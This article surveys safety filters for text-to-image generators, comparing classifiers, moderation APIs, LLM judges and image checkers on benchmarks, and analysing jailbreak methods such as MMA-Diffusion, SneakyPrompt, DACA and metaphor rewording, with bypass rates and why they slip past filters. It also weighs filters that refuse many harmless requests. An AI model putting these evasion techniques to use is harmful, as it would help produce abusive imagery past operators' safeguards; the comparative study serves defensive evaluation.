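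A word matcher flags a prompt if it contains any word on a list of banned words. This takes about a millisecond. But a list that bans "shoot" will flag a request for a photo shoot and miss a description of a killing that doesn't use the word.

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples instead. The three in the benchmark build on BERT or one of its relatives, which are small language models that turn a text into an embedding h. A final layer multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

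P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose h is (2, 1), the weights w are (1.5, −1) and the constant b is −1. The sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, which gives a probability of 73 percent. This is above the usual threshold of 50 percent, so the classifier flags the prompt. If rewording the prompt changes h to (1, 1), the sum falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38 percent, so the prompt passes. The classifiers took between 17 and 31 milliseconds per prompt.

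With a moderation API, the operator sends the prompt to another company's server and gets a verdict back. The benchmark includes OpenAI's API, which is built on GPT-4o and accepts both text and images, according to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. It returns a separate score for each category of harm, and the operator can choose which categories to apply.

An LLM-based check uses a general language model to decide whether a prompt breaks a written policy. Jin and colleagues gave the model short definitions of the nine categories and told it to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". In a second version, they added example prompts for every category. An operator can change such a policy by editing the text, without training a model.

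In the results table, the true positive rate covers harmful and adversarial prompts together, while the last two columns cover only adversarial prompts. For the last column, the team used versions of these prompts with non-dictionary words removed.

| Prompt filter | True positive rate | False positive rate | Adversarial prompts flagged | Cleaned adversarial prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
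| Word matcher | 15.6% | 1.6% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| DistilBERT classifier | 63.5% | 2.2% | 98.2% | 95.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa classifier | 40.7% | 1.1% | 79.1% | 77.3% |
| Azure moderation API | 32.4% | 0.24% | 63.0% | 58.0% |
| Google moderation API | 75.9% | 9.6% | 83.5% | 76.8% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 43.8% | 0.14% | 70.7% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 98.5% | 87.9% |
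| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 76.6% | 6.7% | 97.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 99.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.7% | 97.3% | 85.5% |

The twelfth checker, Llama-Guard-3, is a language model that Meta trained to judge safety. It flagged none of the 15,750 prompts. Its underlying scores separated harmful from harmless prompts a little better than chance, so the threshold or the set-up is probably at fault.

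Most of the filters did better on the adversarial prompts than on ordinary harmful ones, so the pooled rate overstates their performance on the ordinary ones. The figures for each category imply that GPT-4o found about 90 percent of the 3,750 ordinary harmful prompts, GPT-4o-mini 79 percent, OpenAI's API 30 percent and the word matcher 17 percent.

### Low recall can reflect a different policy

OpenAI's API found 5.1 percent of the copyright prompts and 15.6 percent of the disinformation prompts, and Azure's found fewer. These figures are a poor measure of how well the APIs work. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* lists 13 categories, covering harassment, hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm and illicit acts. None covers copyright or disinformation, so the API is working within its policy when it passes a request for a cartoon character.

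This mismatch explains only part of the low recall. Even without the copyright and disinformation prompts, OpenAI's API found only about 35 percent of the harmful prompts. It found just 3.5 percent of the harassment prompts, although harassment is one of its categories. One likely reason is that a moderation model mostly checks whether a message itself harasses someone. A prompt for a picture of teenagers bullying a child doesn't harass anyone, but the benchmark counts it as harmful because of what the picture would show.

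The GPT models had an advantage here because their instructions contained the benchmark's definitions almost word for word, so they were applying the same policy as the annotators. GPT-4o found 88.2 percent of the copyright prompts and 93.7 percent of the disinformation prompts. The same broad definitions may also have caused many of its false positives. For instance, users often name an artist whose style they want, and a strict reader could take that for copyright infringement. Adding examples to the instructions roughly halved the false positive rates of both GPT models, which suggests that the examples helped them match how strictly the annotators applied the definitions.

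OpenAI's API had the highest AUROC of all twelve checkers, 0.933, meaning its scores very reliably ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. It missed so many harmful prompts because its threshold for flagging them is high. An operator could catch more by using the scores with a lower threshold, but this would also cause more false alarms.

The GPT checks give no score to adjust, which also makes their AUROC hard to compare with the others. For a filter that answers only yes or no, and with ties counted as half, the measure reduces to

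AUROC = (true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

For GPT-4o-mini, this gives (0.8395 + 0.8624) / 2 = 0.851, which matches the benchmark's figure. That figure describes the filter at a single setting, whereas the API's figure covers every possible threshold.

### What the rates mean for a million requests

Suppose a service receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. GPT-4o-mini would catch 0.8395 × 1,000, or about 840, of the harmful ones. It would also refuse 0.1376 × 999,000, or about 137,500, of the harmless ones.

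| Prompt filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | 156 | 844 | 15,485 | 1.0% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 438 | 562 | 1,399 | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | 766 | 234 | 66,733 | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 840 | 160 | 137,462 | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 908 | 92 | 547,552 | 0.2% |

GPT-4o-mini catches 402 more harmful requests than OpenAI's API, but it also refuses about 136,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 340 for each extra harmful request caught. With GPT-4o-mini as the filter, someone making 20 innocent pictures would have two or three requests refused. Few commercial services could accept that rate from a filter used alone. GPT-4o would refuse even more, over half of all harmless requests. OpenAI's API would rarely refuse harmless requests, but it lets through more than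 half of the harmful ones, so a service using it would have to rely on a later check.

Real traffic would probably be harder for all of these filters. Most harmful requests are not adversarial, and the filters catch fewer ordinary harmful prompts, about 790 for GPT-4o-mini and 300 for the API. The team also filtered the harmless prompts before the test, which presumably removed some borderline prompts that cause false alarms.

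In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) independently tested the API on other prompts and got similar results, with a true positive rate of 30.0 percent and a false positive rate of 0.21 percent. They mainly wanted to know who is harmed by the errors, so they had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English, then ran the same filters on all versions.

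One of the filters was a DistilBERT-based classifier, probably the same one that appears in the benchmark as NSFW-Text-Classifier. It wrongly flagged 15.6 percent of the harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4 percent in African American English and 43.8 percent in Chicano English. The score for a description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it rose from 0.07 to 0.69 when the wording changed to African American English. The rate of wrongly flagged prompts stayed the same for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English.

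To test whether the classifier was simply reacting to unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until their CLIP embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions. Dialect changed the rate of false alarms or detections by up to 28 percentage points more than typing errors did, so the filters were reacting to dialect in particular. Retraining the classifier on equal amounts of all six varieties removed the bias. OpenAI's API had a different problem, as its detection rate for harmful prompts was slightly lower in dialect, by 3.1 percentage points for African American English and 4.6 for Jamaican English. An average false positive rate does not show these differences, and an operator whose users mostly write standard English might never notice them.

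### Why garbled prompts are easy to spot

The word matcher flagged only about 13 percent of the adversarial prompts, while GPT-4o flagged 99 percent in their original form. MMA-Diffusion searches for a string of tokens that has nearly the same text-encoder embedding as a forbidden prompt but leaves out the words that would give it away. The search doesn't reward good English, so the results tend to be fragments that no person would write. A list of banned words usually has nothing to match in such a string, but a language model can recognize it as abnormal and may also pick up the meaning of the fragments.

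The cleaned prompts offer some support for this. When the team removed the words that are not in a dictionary, GPT-4o's detection rate fell from 99.1 to 87.5 percent and GPT-4o-mini's from 98.5 to 87.9 percent. (Part of the drop may be legitimate, since the removal may also have taken some of the harmful meaning with it.)

The subject of the prompts probably affects detection rates too. The DistilBERT classifier flagged about 97 percent of the adversarial prompts but only 46 percent of the ordinary harmful ones. MMA-Diffusion's adversarial prompts are largely about sex, and this classifier detected sexual content better than any other category of ordinary prompt. OpenAI's API flagged about 70 percent of both the adversarial prompts and the ordinary sexual ones, so the attack does not seem to have reduced its detection rate.

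These rates also don't show whether the prompts still work. *MMA-Diffusion* tuned them on early versions of Stable Diffusion. *InGuard* ran them on five current models, and on each model the prompts produced pornographic pictures less than 26 percent of the time. The benchmark credits a filter for every prompt it stops, including many that would no longer do any harm.

An operator can also instruct the language model to flag garbled text. Jin and colleagues wrote a version of the GPT-4o-mini instructions that adds a tenth category for random strings of characters, nonsense phrases and deliberate misspellings. They don't report a false positive rate for this version. The dialect results are a reason to measure one, because people who spell unconventionally or write in a second language could trigger such a rule without bad intent.

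### The image checkers on the same footing

For the image test, the team ran 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts through ten generators. Human annotators then sorted the images, leaving 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless ones. The multi-headed detector in the table is the five-output classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*. Jin and colleagues also list Stable Diffusion's own checker among the tools they evaluated, but report no figures for it.

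| Image checker | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Multi-headed detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Multi-headed detector, retrained | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| Azure moderation API | 21.4% | 0.12% |
| OpenAI moderation API | 4.0% | 0.30% |
| LlavaGuard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2.9 percent of the harmless pictures, compared with 54.8 percent of the harmless prompts. This may be partly because its instructions for checking pictures left out copyright. It also helps that a checker that sees the finished picture does not have to predict it from the prompt.

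The figure of 4.0 percent for OpenAI's API looks too low to be fair. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested the same service on 1,500 generated pictures that people had rated for harm. The API found 30.4 percent of the sexual pictures and 68.6 percent of the violent ones, and 98.2 percent of the pictures it flagged as sexual were sexual. Its AUROC for sexual content was 0.92, while the benchmark reports 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The benchmark's wider definition of harm, which includes pictures of celebrities, could explain some of this difference but hardly all of it.

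In both tests, the API missed a lot of harmful content at its normal setting. On self-harm, Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.95 but a recall of only 14.9 percent, so a lower threshold would help a great deal. It would not help with stereotypes and hate speech, where the scores were at chance level. Amazon's Rekognition, a rival service, detected 70.7 percent of the sexual pictures, but about a third of the pictures it flagged were false alarms. The team counted even mild content as harmful, which lowers every recall figure somewhat.

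A prompt filter that is too strict to use alone can be paired with a good image checker. An operator can have GPT-4o-mini flag suspicious prompts, generate those pictures anyway, and block only the ones that GPT-4o also flags. In the example with one million requests, suppose that every harmful prompt produces a harmful picture and that the two checks make independent errors. The pair would then catch about 726 of the harmful requests (0.864 × 840), and false refusals would fall from about 137,500 to about 4,000 (0.029 × 137,462).

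Running GPT-4o on every picture instead would catch 864 harmful requests but refuse about 29,000 harmless ones, and would take a million image checks rather than 138,000. The two-stage arrangement is vulnerable to attacks that get a prompt past GPT-4o-mini, because the image checker then never runs.

### Passing the checks is not the same as succeeding

To test whole attacks, Jin and colleagues took 400 harmful prompts, 50 from each category except copyright, and had five attack methods disguise them. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts and the multi-headed detector checked the pictures. GPT-4o then judged whether the pictures that got through were harmful, and people reviewed the ones it called harmful. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5:

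| Attack method | Bypass rate | Attack success rate | Success confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 57.00% | 8.25% | 8.00% |
| PGJ | 51.75% | 5.75% | 5.50% |
| SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 7.00% | 6.75% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.75% | 4.75% | 4.75% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.00% |

DACA and PGJ both use a language model to reword the request in milder, fluent text. Of DACA's 400 prompts, 228 passed both checks, but only 33 of those produced a harmful picture. The rewording had often removed the harmful content, and in those cases it was correct to let the result through. Only 30 percent of DACA's pictures matched the original request. The pattern was the same on the other six generators in the published results, where DACA had a bypass rate of 54 to 59 percent and a success rate of 4.75 to 7.5 percent.

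Ring-A-Bell's prompts contain random-looking tokens, and JailbreakDiffBench attributes the method's failure to how easily a language model detects them. Methods that wrote fluent prompts got past the checks far more often, but usually lost the harmful content.

For SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, the bypass rate and the success rate are identical on all seven generators. Perfect agreement in 21 cases is suspicious and may reflect how JailbreakDiffBench counted failed searches, although SneakyPrompt's search favors pictures close to the forbidden request, which would bring its two rates together.

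JailbreakDiffBench's formal definition of a successful attack requires the picture to match the original request, but the formula behind the published success rates omits this condition, and the team reports the match separately. Including the condition could only lower the rates. Human review could also only lower them, because people rechecked only the pictures that GPT-4o had labelled harmful.

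The benchmark doesn't report how often the same 400 prompts succeed without a disguise, but its other results allow a rough estimate. Averaged over the eight categories, GPT-4o-mini misses about 17 percent of ordinary harmful prompts, and the multi-headed detector misses 46.5 percent of harmful pictures. If these errors were independent and every prompt that got through produced a harmful picture, about 8 percent of undisguised prompts would succeed (0.17 × 0.465), which is close to the rate for the best attack. The true rate is probably lower, since not every harmful prompt produces a harmful picture, but much of the measured success may come from harmful content the two checkers would miss anyway rather than from the disguise.

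A later, much larger study also found that passing a check is weak evidence of harm. In *Open Models, Open Risks*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried three attacks on more than 200 image models from the hosting site Hugging Face. They found that success rates based only on automatic detectors substantially overstate the practical risk, because many of the flagged pictures have drifted from the request or are visibly broken. In JailbreakDiffBench, by contrast, people confirmed nearly all of GPT-4o's verdicts, which suggests that GPT-4o is a better judge than the detectors in common use.

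### Results from 2026 and the limits of the protocol

The language models in the benchmark date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better, particularly on false alarms. All five attacks act through the prompt, so the benchmark doesn't test how the checkers handle attacks that use an uploaded picture, a stored latent or altered weights. Jin and colleagues plan future work that includes closed commercial models and models that edit pictures.

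Other researchers have started to use the same protocol for new defences. Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, describe a system that repairs a picture during generation instead of refusing it. Near the end of denoising, when shapes have become recognizable, a small network called the auditor looks at a decoded preview. If it finds nudity or violence, it marks the region, and a second image model proposes five replacements for that region only. GuardPaint scores each candidate with the formula

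u = max(S − S₀ − 0.01, 0) × B

where S is the auditor's safety score for the repaired picture, S₀ is the score before the repair, and B is its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the repair has suppressed the problem. The score drops to zero if the picture looks bad or no longer fits the prompt. Suppose S₀ is 0.30. A repair with S = 0.80 and B = 0.9 scores 0.49 × 0.9 = 0.441. Another repair with S = 0.95 that has lost the subject of the prompt scores 0, so the program inserts the first one. If every candidate scores 0, it leaves the picture as it was.

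Dhoot and colleagues report that on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA's success rate fell from 8.25 to 1.94 percent and SneakyPrompt's fell from 7.00 to 1.79 percent. On FLUX.1-dev, a newer generator, SneakyPrompt's rate fell only from 8.25 to 6.99 percent.

The improvement is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The team copied the starting figures from the benchmark and calls them undefended, although both of the benchmark's checkers were running when Jin and colleagues measured them. If GuardPaint ran without those checkers, the before and after figures describe different systems. A rate of 1.94 percent also can't come from a single run of the benchmark's 400 prompts, because each success would add 0.25 percentage points.

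The auditor detects only nudity and violence, while the benchmark's prompts also cover hate, disinformation, harassment and other harms. On its own test pictures, it found 78 percent of the nudity and 89 percent of the violence. A harmless picture requires only one quick check at each inspected step, but a repair adds 7 to 8 seconds per step on the older Stable Diffusion models and about 20 seconds on FLUX.1-dev. Dhoot and colleagues did not test attacks designed to evade the auditor, and they say an attacker who knew how it worked might be able to keep it from triggering a repair.

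## Adversarial Nibbler and T2I-RiskyPrompt test prompts that sound harmless

The adversarial prompts in JailbreakDiffBench start as forbidden requests, which a program then rewords. But a prompt can also use ordinary words from the start, without forbidden terms or garbled text, and still produce a harmful picture. Researchers call such prompts implicitly adversarial. A prompt filter can miss them because it judges the meaning of the words, and the harm depends on how the picture looks. The usual example is a prompt about ketchup or red paint, which contains nothing objectionable but may produce a picture of something that looks like blood.

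Harmless-sounding prompts sometimes produce harmful images by accident. In early tests of DALL-E 2, OpenAI used the term "spurious content" for cases such as a request for toys that produces pictures of real guns. The company acknowledged that it had not tested for such cases thoroughly. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that researchers from Google, Harvard and other institutions set up to find more of them.

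### How the public found the prompts

The first round of Adversarial Nibbler ran from July to October 2023 on Dynabench, a website where people test AI models. A participant typed a prompt and got up to 12 pictures from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. If a picture looked harmful, the participant could submit it with the prompt and answer four questions: what strategy the prompt used, how to describe the picture plainly, what kind of harm it showed, and which group of people it targeted. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-picture pairs.

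Fourteen professional raters trained in safety then checked the submissions, with five raters for each pair of prompt and picture. The participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe. A multiplier raised the scores of participants who submitted varied prompts.

For half of the pairs, participants said they had used no particular strategy or didn't know why the picture had gone wrong. Ordinary users could presumably come across such pictures too.

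The collection shows what kinds of failure exist, but not how common they are. With 12 pictures to choose from, a participant could often find a harmful one even if the prompt rarely produced any. More than a third of the pairs came from a single participant. Quaye and colleagues reduced this person's weight in some analyses, but the classifier results below seem to include all the pairs.

### The text classifiers missed most of the prompts that people judged unsafe

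The team ran five proprietary text classifiers on the prompts and seven proprietary image classifiers on the pictures. Each classifier looked for particular harms, such as violence or hate speech. A prompt or picture counted as flagged if any of its classifiers gave a high probability of harm. Its human label was safe if at least three of the five raters called it safe, and unsafe otherwise.

| Item and human verdict | Classifiers passed it | Classifiers flagged it |
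|---|---|---|
| Prompt, safe | 43.9% | 8.6% |
| Prompt, unsafe | 32.8% | 14.8% |
| Picture, safe | 25.7% | 3.7% |
| Picture, unsafe | 9.9% | 60.6% |

The text classifiers missed about 69 percent of the prompts that people judged unsafe (32.8 / (32.8 + 14.8)) and flagged about 16 percent of those that people judged safe.

The raters judged nearly half of the prompts unsafe, even though the contest asked for prompts that look safe. Quaye and colleagues explain that people notice hints in the context that the classifiers miss. The order of the questions probably contributed as well. The raters judged the picture first and could still see it when they judged the prompt, whereas a prompt filter works without the picture. Some of the 69 percent may therefore be due to hindsight.

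People and classifiers agreed that the prompt was safe in 657 cases, but the raters judged 64 percent of the resulting pictures unsafe. In these roughly 420 cases, the text classifiers matched human judgment of the prompt, so a better text classifier would have helped only if it were stricter than people are.

The detection rate also depended on the wording. Among the prompts that people judged unsafe, the text classifiers detected 55 percent of those that used sensitive terms, such as the name of a religion or an ethnic group. They detected 34 percent of those that relied on visual similarity and 9 percent of those that used coded language, such as slang or euphemisms.

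Extending a list of banned words would not solve this. Many of the words the team linked to sexual pictures were ordinary art vocabulary, such as "digital", "light" and "illustration", which an operator could hardly ban.

### The image classifiers did well on nudity and poorly on violence

In nearly 10 percent of all pairs, people saw a harm in the picture that the image classifiers missed. That is 14 percent of the harmful pictures. This is much better than the text result, partly because sexual pictures made up about half of the collection and the classifiers missed only 0.5 percent of those that people judged unsafe. They missed 41 percent of the violent ones and most of the pictures with stereotypes or hate symbols, though there were only 21 and 12 of these, respectively, too few for a reliable rate.

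The numbers are small partly because people disagreed about what counts. Participants reported stereotypes or bias in 407 pairs, but a majority of the raters confirmed this in only three. Quaye and colleagues think people's backgrounds and experiences strongly affect what they see as a stereotype. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reused the contest's pairs to study such differences. A filter can't be accurate on a category like this until its operator decides whose judgement it should match.

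Some freely available tools did worse than the proprietary classifiers. Perspective, a service that scores online comments for toxicity, caught less than 1 percent of the unsafe prompts. A small open classifier caught 61 percent but also flagged 48 percent of the safe prompts. Stable Diffusion's safety checker caught 40 percent of the unsafe pictures.

The contest continued after the 2024 study. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports 6,105 prompts over four rounds, or 3,748 without duplicates. The collection was still lopsided, with eight times as many prompts in the sexual category as in the hate category.

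### T2I-RiskyPrompt covers more kinds of harm

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) provides a more balanced collection, which makes it easier to compare filters across categories. It contains 6,432 prompts in 14 categories. The categories come from the usage policies of seven companies and platforms, and include logos, cartoon characters, political figures and several kinds of crime as well as pornography and violence.

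The team started with 12,251 prompts, some from older collections and some written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o also reworded most of them so that each stated its risk clearly. The team then removed near-duplicates and ran the rest through two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. People looked at the pictures, dropped every prompt that failed to produce the intended content, and noted which visible elements made the remaining pictures risky.

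These prompts are therefore plainly worded, whereas the Nibbler contest asked for prompts that sound harmless. The plain wording shows how filters perform when the harm is easy to recognize, and the team then disguised some of the prompts to see how the results changed.

The main measure is the risk ratio, the share of prompts for which at least one of two generated pictures was risky and reached the user. The team generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested four filters: a keyword list, a text classifier, an image classifier trained to find NSFW content, and Q16, which sorts pictures into acceptable and inappropriate. The last column gives the results with all four filters running together. Lower figures are better.

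| Category | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | NSFW image classifier | Q16 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 categories | 0.790 | 0.119 | 0.170 | 0.662 | 0.510 | 0.089 |
| Explicit pornography | 0.976 | 0.021 | 0.013 | 0.172 | 0.834 | 0.000 |
| Weapons and conflict | 0.846 | 0.222 | 0.110 | 0.816 | 0.365 | 0.181 |
| Terrifying content | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.276 | 0.837 | 0.250 | 0.182 |
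| Drug crimes | 0.741 | 0.010 | 0.028 | 0.726 | 0.247 | 0.010 |
| Logos | 0.737 | 0.023 | 0.627 | 0.737 | 0.720 | 0.023 |
| Political figures | 0.914 | 0.178 | 0.307 | 0.912 | 0.757 | 0.177 |

The text classifier's column contains at least one error. Its 14 published category figures average 0.247, not the stated 0.170, while the other filters' averages match their category figures. Its weapons figure also looks doubtful, because it is lower than the figure for all four filters combined, which should block everything that any one of them blocks.

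The keyword list's figure of 0.119 is easier to explain, because the list was built from the same prompts it was tested on. It would surely do worse on new ones. Zhang and colleagues found that existing lists did not cover the range of their prompts, so they had GPT-4o extract risky keywords from the prompts themselves. For most categories they kept about the 20 most frequent words. For logos, cartoon characters and political figures they included every name that appeared in the prompts, 840 entries in all. The list therefore recognized every logo and cartoon prompt in the collection. By comparison, the ready-made word matcher in JailbreakDiffBench found only about one in six harmful prompts.

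### Each image filter works for some categories and not others

The NSFW image classifier lowered the risk ratio for explicit pornography from 0.976 to 0.172, but for weapons and conflict only from 0.846 to 0.816. It made no difference for logos. Q16 did nearly the reverse, with little effect on pornography and a large effect on weapons, drugs and terrifying content. An operator who tested the NSFW classifier only on nudity would overestimate how well it works on other content, while its average risk ratio of 0.662 would make it seem nearly useless even for pornography.

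Generators show the same emphasis on nudity. Zhang and colleagues ran the prompts without filters on eight open models. One of them, PixArt, had a risk ratio of 0.208 for explicit pornography but more than 0.9 for weapons. They conclude that developers have focused on preventing pornography and neglected other risks. They also found that more capable models tended to produce risky pictures more often, with Stable Diffusion 3 the highest at 0.923. Their selection of prompts probably exaggerates this tendency, because they kept only prompts that had already produced risky pictures on Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

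In T2I-RiskyPrompt, the two text filters did much better on average than the two image filters. Zhang and colleagues argue that risk is easier to identify in a prompt, where a few specific words usually reveal it, than in a picture, where it can take many visual forms. In the Nibbler contest, however, the image classifiers did far better than the text classifiers. Much of the difference must come from the wording of the prompts, since the T2I-RiskyPrompt team asked GPT-4o to make the risk explicit, while the Nibbler team rewarded people for hiding it. The tools also differed, with Nibbler using seven image classifiers for different harms and T2I-RiskyPrompt using two fairly narrow ones.

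### Invented words and metaphors

To see what happens when the risk is less explicit, the team took 700 of its prompts, 50 from each category, and had published attack methods disguise them. Two of the methods, MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt, replace risky words with invented ones that the generator still associates with the forbidden content. A third, which members of the same team developed, has language models rewrite the prompt as a metaphor. These are the average risk ratios on Stable Diffusion 1.4:

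| Filter | Original prompts | Invented words, MMA-Diffusion | Invented words, SneakyPrompt | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Text classifier | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| All four filters | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

(The keyword list had a risk ratio of 0.119 on the full collection and only 0.02 here, so these 700 prompts may not be typical.)

As in JailbreakDiffBench, MMA-Diffusion's prompts mostly got past the keyword list but not the text classifier. Metaphors were harder for the text classifier to detect because they use ordinary words in fluent sentences and express the risky meaning only indirectly.

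The division is less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest. SneakyPrompt also invents words, but it did better against the text classifier than against the keyword list, perhaps because it keeps searching for replacements and can adapt to whichever filter it faces. Metaphors also got past the keyword list fairly often, though less often than they got past the classifier.

### Combining filters helps less than the numbers suggest

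Running all four filters lowered the average risk ratio to 0.089 on the original prompts. With metaphors it was 0.25, half the figure for the text classifier alone. If the four filters had made independent errors on the original prompts, the ratio would have been about 0.02. The actual figure is more than four times as high because the filters tend to miss the same prompts. For political figures, adding three filters to the keyword list lowered the ratio only from 0.178 to 0.177.

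The combination also depends heavily on the custom list. None of the other three filters recognizes logos well, and without the list the risk ratio in that category would be roughly 0.6.

Commercial moderation tools have similar gaps. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested OpenAI's service, Amazon's Rekognition and ShieldGemma, an open model from Google. For hate speech, OpenAI's service detected 4.3 percent of the harmful pictures, Rekognition 6.8 percent and ShieldGemma 56.0 percent. Blocking every picture that any of the three flagged would catch between 56 and 67 percent, depending on how much their detections overlap. But more than three quarters of ShieldGemma's flags were wrong, and the combined filter would repeat those mistakes. For stereotypes, the best of the three detected 31.7 percent, and fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct.

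Some hateful pictures get past these tools because the hateful part is text in the picture. Generators often misspell or distort text, and Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that a moderation tool may then miss words that a person can still read.

T2I-RiskyPrompt contains no harmless prompts, so testing on it can't measure how many false alarms the combination raises. The keyword list gives some idea, since it includes "dark", "ants", "bag", "store" and "money", as well as the first names Alice and Anna, which belong to cartoon characters. A filter that simply matched these words would stop many innocent requests.

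JailbreakDiffBench reports that Q16 flagged 6.4 percent of harmless pictures and that what appears to be the same text classifier flagged 14.6 percent of harmless prompts. If their errors are independent, the two filters together would stop about 20 percent of harmless requests (1 − 0.854 × 0.936), before counting the keyword list and the other image classifier.

Better measurements would need borderline harmless prompts, such as a genuine request for a picture of spilled ketchup, because a filter tuned to catch implicitly adversarial prompts would be most likely to refuse these. *InGuard* points out that most safety benchmarks for image generators release only risky prompts. The Six-CD benchmark does include harmless ones, made by deleting the unwanted concept from a risky prompt or by taking captions from the web, but neither kind is meant to test borderline cases.

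### Newer checks based on language models

Evidence so far is mixed on whether a large language model, which can reason about what a scene would look like, handles indirect wording better than a small classifier. In JailbreakDiffBench, GPT-4o-mini let through many prompts that another language model had reworded in milder terms, though most of those had lost their harmful content. In *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) found that harmless-sounding prompts are much harder to detect than explicit ones, even when a small language model checks the text.

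When a prompt contains too little evidence of harm, the operator has to run an image checker on every picture. The two-stage arrangement described earlier, which checks only pictures from suspicious prompts, would not work here because an implicitly adversarial prompt does not look suspicious.

Language models that accept images can judge whether a picture is risky, but their accuracy depends heavily on their instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested several on pictures from their collection. When the instructions contained only general definitions of the categories, a small model called Qwen-2.5-VL-3B recognized 71.0 percent of the risky pictures. When they instead listed the visible elements that people had noted for each picture's prompt, it recognized 91.8 percent. For illegal trade, the figure rose from 2.4 to 86.0 percent. A model can easily pass a picture of two people exchanging a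 bag in an alley unless it has been told to look for that. With the general definitions, a version about ten times the size recognized only 72.8 percent of the risky pictures, far fewer than the small model did with detailed instructions.

Nobody can give a working filter notes on a picture that hasn't been seen yet, but the filter's operator can write a policy that lists visible signs of each harm instead of an abstract definition. It is unclear whether such a policy would cause more false alarms, because Zhang and colleagues tested the judges only on risky pictures, where a model that always answers "yes" would get a perfect score.

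## Latent Guard and GuardT2I check the prompt as the image model reads it

Word lists, toxicity classifiers and LLM-based checks examine the prompt's text without using the image model. A toxicity classifier has its own text encoder, trained on different data from the generator's, so the two can give the same string quite different meanings. Attacks such as MMA-Diffusion exploit this mismatch by using strings whose embeddings in the generator's encoder are close to a forbidden prompt's, but which a separate filter may not flag.

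A filter that uses the generator's own embedding of the prompt is harder to fool, because the prompt can produce the forbidden picture only if that embedding carries the forbidden meaning. But the filter still has to recognize which embeddings are harmful, and the prompt's other words make this harder. "A man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be close together although only one describes violence.

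### Latent Guard compares the prompt with a list of concepts

*Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) adds a small trainable layer on top of the generator's unchanged text encoder. The operator supplies a list of forbidden concepts, such as "murder", and the filter compares each prompt with every concept on the list.

The text encoder turns the concept and the prompt into embeddings, one for each token. The added layer then applies cross-attention, using the concept for the queries and the prompt's tokens for the keys and values. Tokens related to the concept get large weights. Suppose the concept "murder" has a score of 3 with "murdered" and 0 with "a", "man" and "gets". Softmax gives "murdered" a weight of e³/(e³ + 3), or 0.87, compared with 0.25 in a plain average. The resulting embedding of the prompt emphasizes whatever is relevant to murder.

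The filter then computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and the concept's own. The filter blocks the prompt if the similarity is above a fixed threshold for any concept on the list. The operator can compute the concepts' embeddings in advance, so checking a prompt against 578 concepts takes about a millisecond. Adding a concept, such as the name of a newly elected president, requires no retraining.

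To train the layer, the team had a language model write prompts around harmful concepts and then rewrite each prompt without the concept, changing as little else as possible. Training moves each concept's embedding towards prompts that contain it and away from their harmless versions and unrelated prompts. When the team left the harmless versions out of training, the AUROC on reworded prompts fell from 0.914 to 0.607. The full dataset, CoPro, has 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts, and training took about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

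The team trained on 578 of the concepts and kept 145 for testing. Each test set contains equal numbers of harmless and harmful prompts, so guessing would be right half the time. The harmful prompts name the concept explicitly, use a synonym, or replace it with an adversarial string that has nearly the same embedding. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for the 145 new concepts.

| Method | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
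|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Similarity of plain CLIP embeddings | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Similarity of BERT embeddings | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

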